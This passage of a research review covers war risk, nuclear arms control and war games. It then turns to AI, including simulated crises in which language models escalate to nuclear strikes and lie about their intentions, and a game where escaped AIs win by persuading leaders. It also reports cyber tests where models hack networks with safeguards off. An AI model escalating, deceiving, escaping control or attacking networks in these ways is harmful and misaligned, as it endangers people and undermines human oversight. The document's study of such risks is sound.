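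Estimates of future wars are more useful for planning a long deliberation than the argument about the past. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. Braumoeller estimated a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceeded 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. Clauset's figure implies a risk of about 5% per decade and a less than 1% chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years. Braumoeller's implies a risk of about 1% per decade and about a 25% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. Humanity recovered from two world wars and could perhaps resume deliberating after a third. Both estimates assume that the future will resemble the past two centuries, which is doubtful if weapons change as much as people expect.

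### Two powers, several or one

Political scientists have long disagreed about how many great powers are safest. In 1964, Kenneth Waltz argued for two, because each superpower could retaliate after an attack and was strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. With more powers, he thought, leaders would have too many rivals to watch and would eventually misjudge one. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the same year that divided attention makes war less likely, because a government with several rivals can't put all its resources into an arms race against one, and because an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next.

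Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), suggested that the two sides were talking about different things. Waltz was mainly interested in how many states were strong, while Deutsch and Singer were interested in how states grouped themselves. In the Second World War, for example, power was spread among several major states, but nearly all of them belonged to one of two hostile camps. Wayman compared measures of both with the record of wars from 1816 to 1965 and found that wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power. When alliances formed two hostile blocs, there was more war in the twentieth century, though not in the nineteenth.

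Wayman explains the first result by arguing that a power which needs its allies can't restrain them. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and had only one major ally in Europe, so it promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia whatever happened. A superpower with a secure deterrent could have let its ally back down. This is a reason to worry about an AI race in which the leading states depend on a few smaller ones, particularly Taiwan, for advanced chips. Wayman's evidence suggests that the safest arrangement would be two self-sufficient powers with many countries friendly to both. However, his correlations rest on only a handful of international systems, and the Cold War is the main example of two dominant powers.

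The number of powers may also matter less than the weapons they have. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes Ted Hopf's comparison of European wars in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. The number of great powers changed between the two periods, but the frequency of war stayed roughly the same. Hopf attributed this to the balance between attack and defence, which had not changed either.

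The years since the Cold War are the only modern period with a single great power. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a world would be peaceful because no country could challenge the United States for leadership. Monteiro replied that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025), which uses a dataset going back to 1776, likewise found that American interventions were more frequent after 1990, when the country had no equal.

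Monteiro did not claim to have tested his theory, since two decades with a single great power were too few, and he agreed with Wohlforth that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. The American wars after 1989 killed many people but never threatened to end civilisation, so if the aim is to protect a long deliberation, the record of this period is better than it first appears.

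Monteiro's theory is less useful for judging a power that used AI to gain lasting control, because it covers only a leader that other states can still defy. He notes that several of them could deter the United States with nuclear weapons. Empires came closer to total control. Rome kept a relative peace within its borders for about two centuries, but after that its generals often fought one another for the throne.

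### The yearly risk of nuclear war

There has been no nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only risks above about 4% a year.

People look to near misses for evidence about the risk of nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a full-scale Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

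AI has already contributed to a milder incident. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) describes a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces hurriedly prepared to intercept it. Biddle thinks this could have led to human extinction. That seems exaggerated, since many steps separate stopping a ship from a nuclear war, but a mistake like this would be far more dangerous during a crisis.

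Near misses may mean that the world came within one man's judgement of disaster, or that there were enough checks to catch each error. Arkhipov's case supports the first, more frightening view, because nothing required him to be on that particular submarine. The 1979 false alarm supports the second, because American officers compared the warning with radar and satellite data and soon found that nothing was coming.

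In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modeled one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. They combined the frequency of false alarms with estimates of how often one would look serious enough to reach the leaders, and how likely the leaders would then be to launch. Their 90% range for the yearly risk ran from 0.02% to 7%. A yearly risk of 0.02% would give the world an 82% chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years, while 7% would give it less than an even chance of avoiding one for a decade. The model helps identify which safeguards matter, but it hardly narrows down the total risk, especially as it omits deliberate attacks and every other pair of countries.

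In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 110 nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median among 41 forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 1%. These are equivalent to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Nobody knows whether the experts' knowledge of nuclear weapons or the forecasters' skill at judging probabilities matters more for predicting an event that has never happened. Both groups thought that a package of six measures, including more secure crisis communications, would roughly halve the risk.

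If the true figure is near these medians, nuclear war is a tolerable danger for a ten-year pause but a serious one for a thousand-year deliberation. Governments have little reason to reduce the danger further. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer but an eventual one far worse. People alive now get most of the benefit, and later generations inherit much of the risk. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians believe they could well die in a nuclear war, yet few call it one of their country's biggest problems. A multipolar world with dangerous AI could persist in the same way, with each generation judging disaster unlikely in its own time.

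### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that governments will attack a rival's project before it succeeds. "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities to delay its nuclear program, or seriously considered doing so. The threat of a bomb was seldom enough to prompt this without a history of hostility. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had already fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

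Governments have attacked nuclear programmes only in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iraq repeatedly bombed one in Iran in the 1980s. The United States considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union raised the idea in 1969, when China already had a few bombs, but neither went ahead.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually delayed them for some time. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor with a larger and more secret programme, but Syria does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An early American intelligence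 assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In February 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran again.

This record offers some evidence that states will use force to stop a dangerous project, and that even a successful strike may have to be repeated. It offers almost no evidence that China and the United States would attack each other's AI projects and stop there. Both have nuclear weapons, and great powers that considered attacking a large rival's nuclear programme in the past decided that an attack was too risky or that they could accept the result.

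### How long arms control has lasted

Treaties have limited the weapons of rival powers for decades at a time, but most of the important ones have ended.

| Treaty | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
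| START I | 1994–2009 | It expired as planned |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired with no replacement |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea left in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |

New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), ending the last treaty limits on the size of the American and Russian arsenals. The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

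Agreements of this kind usually last at least ten years, so a ten-year agreement on AI would not have to be unusually durable. The missile defence treaty lasted thirty years and remained in force after the Soviet Union, one of its two original parties, dissolved. But none of the treaties in the table has lasted sixty years, so a deliberation lasting centuries would need a series of agreements, each ready before the previous one collapsed.

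A treaty can also remain in force while one party ignores it. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The truth came out only in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted it. The breach didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A secret AI project on that scale might be much harder for the other side to survive.

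The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so rarely act together against threats to everyone. He compared the failure to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–46, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968–72, and the politics of AI since 2014. According to the abstract of his dissertation, on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, success depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger. When they saw the threat as a national security issue, each feared the others more than the shared threat. He thought a stable distribution of power, the beliefs of individual leaders, and the influence of domestic groups made agreement more likely.

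Three cases can't establish a general law, and the last was still unfolding when he wrote. But his emphasis on a stable distribution of power fits the history of arms control. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. This weakens the hope that the danger of AI will by itself bring rivals together, because the danger may be greatest when their relative power is changing fastest.

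### What carries over to AI

Nuclear history is most useful for understanding how governments behave. They distrust offers that would preserve a rival's lead, they misjudge how long a monopoly will last, and they can make deals with enemies once neither side expects to win. These behaviors don't depend on the technology of the bomb. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for strategic problems, such as "second strike", examples of plans that failed, and evidence that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful weapon.

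The practical details of nuclear arms control are much harder to transfer to AI. Fujimoto and Benz repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison set out in 2023. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need bulky physical materials, whereas AI is software. And AI changes so quickly that a treaty might be out of date before negotiators finished it. The contrast over materials is a little overstated, because the most advanced AI still needs enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to count than software.

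A larger problem for the multipolar case is that deterrence with AI may require rough equality, while nuclear deterrence does not. China deterred both superpowers for decades with a few hundred warheads or fewer, because even a handful of them could destroy cities. Once a country can be sure of retaliating, an enemy gains little by building another thousand bombs. There may be no similar point at which a country has enough AI. If a system twice as capable can find and disable the weaker one, a country that falls behind loses its deterrent, and every country has to keep racing. The nuclear comparison would be stronger if Fearon is right that nuclear powers could protect their weapons even from superintelligence.

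Nuclear weapons also have no aims of their own. Gunitsky, who served on Sears's doctoral committee, doubts in *We're all going to die* (2026) that anyone could deter a misaligned AI the way states deter each other. Deterrence works on states because they have cities and people to lose. An AI has neither, and threatening to switch it off would achieve little if it doesn't care about surviving or has copied itself elsewhere.

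Gunitsky thinks relations between governments and their armies are a closer match. A ruler needs an army strong enough to win wars, but an army that strong can also overthrow him. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and stop units from communicating with each other, which protects the ruler but makes the army worse at fighting. Limits on what an AI may do similarly give up some capability for safety. A government with no rivals could accept that, but one that expected to be attacked would be under pressure to remove the limits, much as a ruler facing invasion has to trust his best generals.

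## War games and simulated crises, with people and with AI models

No two governments have yet confronted each other with superintelligence within reach, so researchers have simulated such confrontations in games. People or language models play governments and companies and decide how to respond to a crisis. A referee or a set of rules determines what happens next.

A war game is most useful for revealing moves and misunderstandings that its organisers hadn't thought of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent who wants to win will often think of one of those things. Games also let people feel incentives that they might dismiss when reading about them, such as the pressure to act before a rival does.

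War games and simulated crises can't be used to estimate how likely a war is. If 8 of 20 games end in war, that doesn't mean the real chance of war is 40%, because the organisers chose to start with a crisis, picked the players and decided what each move would lead to. Running another thousand games would give a more precise estimate of how often such players go to war under these rules, but not of how often real governments would get into such a crisis or how they would behave in it.

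### People playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules the next year. Its players run the United States, China and leading AI companies, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 games that facilitators oversaw over four years. In these games, players often made international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Computer security mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

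TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was now more likely. That was only the moderator's judgement, but the American move is informative because the team wanted to protect its lead and gave its rival a stronger reason to fight.

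RAND's games are shorter and more numerous. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the institute has run hundreds. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president and respond to a crisis over two turns. China's moves are scripted, so the games can show what Americans might recommend but not whether two governments could reach a deal.

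*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China decides to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already done so and asks for government help. Although all the players had read the same briefing, those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it would somewhat reduce stability in a crisis. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with China. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that a government's choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on what it thinks winning would bring.

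In another scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. The players don't learn until the second turn that AI agents have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computers. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage (MAIM), because a government that blames the wrong culprit may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

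RAND has also used the format to simulate a crisis over a virus made with the help of AI, in ten exercises with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). It has run other exercises with European officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, and the cabinet at first had some leverage over how the model was run. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the cabinet lost its leverage. A world with many AI developers would have this problem all the time, unless governments could restrain every developer near the frontier.

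A few games have tested a slowdown deal. The AI Futures Project runs an exercise lasting six hours or more, in which one player controls the AIs and draws their goals at random from a range that includes hostile ones. In a game resembling its Plan A, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another game, China had the competent, very worried government, and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won that game easily. China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unafraid of an AI takeover, and even trading partners such as Brazil would not back China's proposal for fear of opposing Washington.

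Two games are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China hardly any time to bargain. Still, the contrast suggests that the number of powers may matter less than which one wants the deal, because a leader can offer to stop while a country that is behind can only ask it to.

In the second game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. MAIM relies on threatening this kind of attack, but it didn't save the humans. It also made Taiwan more valuable, because a month's output from its chip factories was now a larger share of the world's remaining compute. Supporters of sabotage rarely discuss this effect, which could move the conflict to a place where the great powers are already close to fighting.

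The AIs won partly by persuasion. Every important leader came to rely on an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited quarrels between humans. But a person decided how persuasive the AIs were, and one player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive. Players have also complained that results depend on quick rulings by whoever runs the game.

### Language models playing states

Some exercises now include both human and AI players. *Red Kraken* describes a game on cyber conflict that CSIS, a policy institute in Washington, held in July 2026. Members of Congress played the United States, and an AI agent played China. Other researchers use only AI players, which lets them run many more games.

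In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies.

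Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer AI models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each game had two rival superpowers, loosely modelled on those of the early Cold War. On every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Accidents occasionally made a nuclear move more violent than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

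At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a full strategic strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower step that an accident escalated to all-out war. The list of options included eight kinds of concession, from a token gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions. Models that backed down only reduced their level of violence.

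Threats seldom made the other side back down. It de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and 18% of the time after actual use of a nuclear weapon. If the models behaved as governments do, this would be a bad sign for any balance of power that depends on deterrence.

Whether a game had a deadline seemed to matter as much as which model was playing:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
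|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out three games in which a model played a copy of itself.) GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent expected this to continue. On turn 19, facing defeat, it launched a large nuclear attack. Its long record of restraint was poor evidence of what it would do when time ran out, and the same may be true of a state that is about to lose its deterrent.

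The deadline effect could be partly chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, there would have been about a 6% chance that the four games without deadlines were all wins or all losses. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The rules are a bigger problem. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the brief for one leader described him as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Escalating under these conditions doesn't show that a model is callous. Payne replies that all three models had the same briefs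 and played both sides, yet behaved very differently. This shows that the rules and briefs did not determine everything the models did, but all three were still playing a game that rewarded escalation.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of an open-ended crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing territory. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Each pair played only once, but if the difference is real, the stability of a world in which states rely on AI advisers could depend on which AI they use.

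Results from later experiments are less alarming, but not very reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

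These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games that long would include it. The rest of the gap between that and Payne's 95% probably comes from the rules and from each side's escalation provoking the other's.

When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, its advice often changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for only three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

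Models that showed restraint in a crisis were not always willing to make deals. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis, though it turned down arms control more often than most. But when the researchers allowed answers outside the listed options in a small sample of arms control questions, the models rejected those options in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Real negotiators would have thought of that themselves, so a game that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" may make agreement look harder than it is.

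A model's willingness to launch a nuclear strike can depend on the language it reasons in, which makes that disposition hard to call stable. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision about whether to destroy a defenceless opponent with no risk of retaliation. In the version where the model's side was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2, which was very restrained in Payne's open-ended games, launched in all 30 English runs. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude to reason in Japanese, it launched 37% of the time, compared with 93% when told to reason in English.

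The set-up also mattered in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), where all eight models playing a game about Greenland escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion.

Models are not always more warlike than people. In a Taiwan crisis game in December 2024, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, the human team kept escalating while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants, and both groups chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that models adopted more extreme policies than people in simplified AI development races. Variety among decision-makers may itself be a safeguard, because governments that all took advice from similar models might make the same mistake at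 the same time.

### Whether AI agents can keep cooperating

Getting through one crisis is a small part of staying at peace. Deliberation requires all parties to restrain themselves for years while each has some reason to cheat. Experiments with shared resources resemble this situation more closely than simulated crises do.

The best known is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and each agent privately decides how much to catch each round. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

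With a full lake, the five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely, but taking slightly more soon depletes it. If each takes 12, 40 units remain and double to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which double to 40, too few for each agent to take 12 in the third round.

Most groups used up the resource they shared. Even the best model in the original study kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of what they took.

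In the standard game, the agents learn what everyone caught and can talk before the next round, and Piatti and colleagues found that this communication was critical to the successes. It also helped to add a line to the prompt saying what would happen to the stock if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) calls universalization. This line is partly a moral appeal, but it also gives the agents the result of a calculation they would otherwise have to do themselves. These findings are encouraging for human diplomacy, since governments can talk to each other and have staff who can do such calculations.

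Greater intelligence is a less dependable remedy. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. In one, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could pay to punish those who contributed too little to a common pot. Some ordinary models sustained a high level of cooperation, while models trained to reason at length often took advantage of the others. Both kinds of model could punish, so having sanctions available was not enough to ensure cooperation.

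Someone also has to adopt the sanctions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, but voted them down. Rival powers may likewise refuse to ratify a treaty they know would keep them safe, a problem familiar from climate negotiations.

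Giving one agent more authority may be a way to avoid this. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that an elected leader can steer a group towards sustainable policies. This falls well short of a singleton, because the others choose the leader, but it suggests that the useful arrangements may lie between equal rivals and a single ruler.

The fishery is easier than AI rivalry in some ways. No agent can destroy another or grow ten times as strong in a month, and in the standard game everyone sees what the others took. Real powers would have to verify each other's restraint and cope with sudden shifts in strength. But the fishery is harder in another way, because the agents can't build trade, friendships or inspection agencies over decades, as countries can.

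### Role-play, fiction and the lack of real stakes

A model that launches missiles in a game may only be playing the game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the choice as a move in something like a board game. Their launches in that game are weak evidence of what they would advise a real president. They may still matter, because an official could get around a refusal in the same way, and armed forces do use war games to plan.

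Models are also trained on a lot of Cold War strategy and many thrillers, in which crises rarely end with both sides backing down. Payne suggests that strategic writing about usable tactical weapons may explain why his models treated them so casually. The influence of this training text is a strong objection to using the simulations to predict human leaders, but a much weaker one to using them to predict AI advisers, because the real advisers will have been trained on the same text.

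The lack of real stakes affects human players too, because an official in a two-hour exercise does not fear for her children. Payne thinks intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, games of every kind probably make human leaders look more reckless than they would be in a real crisis, but show more accurately how a machine that feels no fear in either setting would behave. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That helps, although Jensen and colleagues point out that models can still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

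More runs would fix some of these weaknesses, and newer models would fix others, since all the models in Payne's, Touchent's and Jensen's experiments are older than the best available in late 2026. But the games would still be too short. The longest of these simulations lasts 40 turns, and most human games are over in an afternoon. None takes players through ten years of an agreement, with elections, recessions, new inventions and officials who never met the people who signed it.

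## Attack, defence and accidents: what tests and incidents show

Researchers can study without games whether defence can keep pace with attack as more countries and companies get powerful AI. A multipolar world can survive a few reckless members if defence keeps pace, but otherwise it might come to resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, rather than the usual question of whether AI helps one side more than the other. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. A small army can't guard all of a long border, so even a small invading force can find a gap, but a large enough army can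 cover all of it.

Suppose, for example, that a software program has 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them, x, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number 100 × x × (1 − x).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance the attacker has at least one |
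|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker until both sides find half of them, and help the defender after that. In War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the end of this process, when the defender has found every flaw that anyone could discover. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so in this example the defender isn't reasonably safe until both sides find almost all of them. Programmers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

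The defender benefits in the end only if it repairs the flaws it finds. If it repaired just half, the attacker would gain from every improvement in the tools, and 50 flaws would still be open when both sides had found everything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the result assumes companies will invest in defence, when many are slow to do so.

Some technologies may never reach the stage that favours defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that military technologies vary greatly and that missiles probably favour attack. It suggests that biology could be similar, because even a very good AI model might not find a cure for something toxic that a somewhat weaker model had helped design.

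The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Some people argue that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that death rates don't measure the balance. For instance, nuclear weapons made it far cheaper to destroy a city, but the great powers then fought each other less.

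### Favouring defence on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in "My Techno-Optimism" (2023) that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early warning of epidemics, more secure software, and food and energy supplies that can survive a disaster.

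Buterin offers this as an alternative both to unrestrained AI development and to putting one trusted group in charge of AI. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful ruler. He points to Switzerland, where mountains helped self-governing communities resist larger neighbours. If he is right, air filters and secure computers, which are of little use to a dictator, could provide some of the protection that Bostrom sought through surveillance.

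In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that the defences might not be ready in time. He suggested building AI hardware so that, in an emergency, international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. That would require much of the cooperation between governments that defensive technology was supposed to make less necessary.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* makes a more basic objection, that technologies aren't offensive or defensive in themselves. A missile shield protects cities, but it can also let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation, which makes Jervis's security dilemma worse. On this view, "Peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation", although some biological defences are promising. The objection applies strongly to anything that weakens a rival's deterrent, but much less to clean air in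 schools, which can't be used to conquer a country.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that working out whether attack or defence has the advantage isn't very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for someone who funds security research, but a government judging whether a divided world can last still needs to know how far the balance is likely to move.

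### Breaking into networks and repairing them

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the test.

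AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's design. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

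Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at the 95% confidence level, a success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public could do with them. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the software also lacked recent patches, one standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

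Other features of the test may have made it harder for the model than a real attack. The simulated company had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, and a human expert guiding the model might have improved its results. The missing security team may also matter less than one would hope. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which US government testers gained deep access to two organisations that run essential services. One security team detected and contained the first intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to give a rate, but the exercises show that having a security team doesn't guarantee that an attack will be stopped.

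AI also helps people find software flaws so that they can repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so that they could check their own software before attackers had a similar one. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

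Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months. If the same were true of all software, attackers would gain from every improvement in the tools that find flaws.

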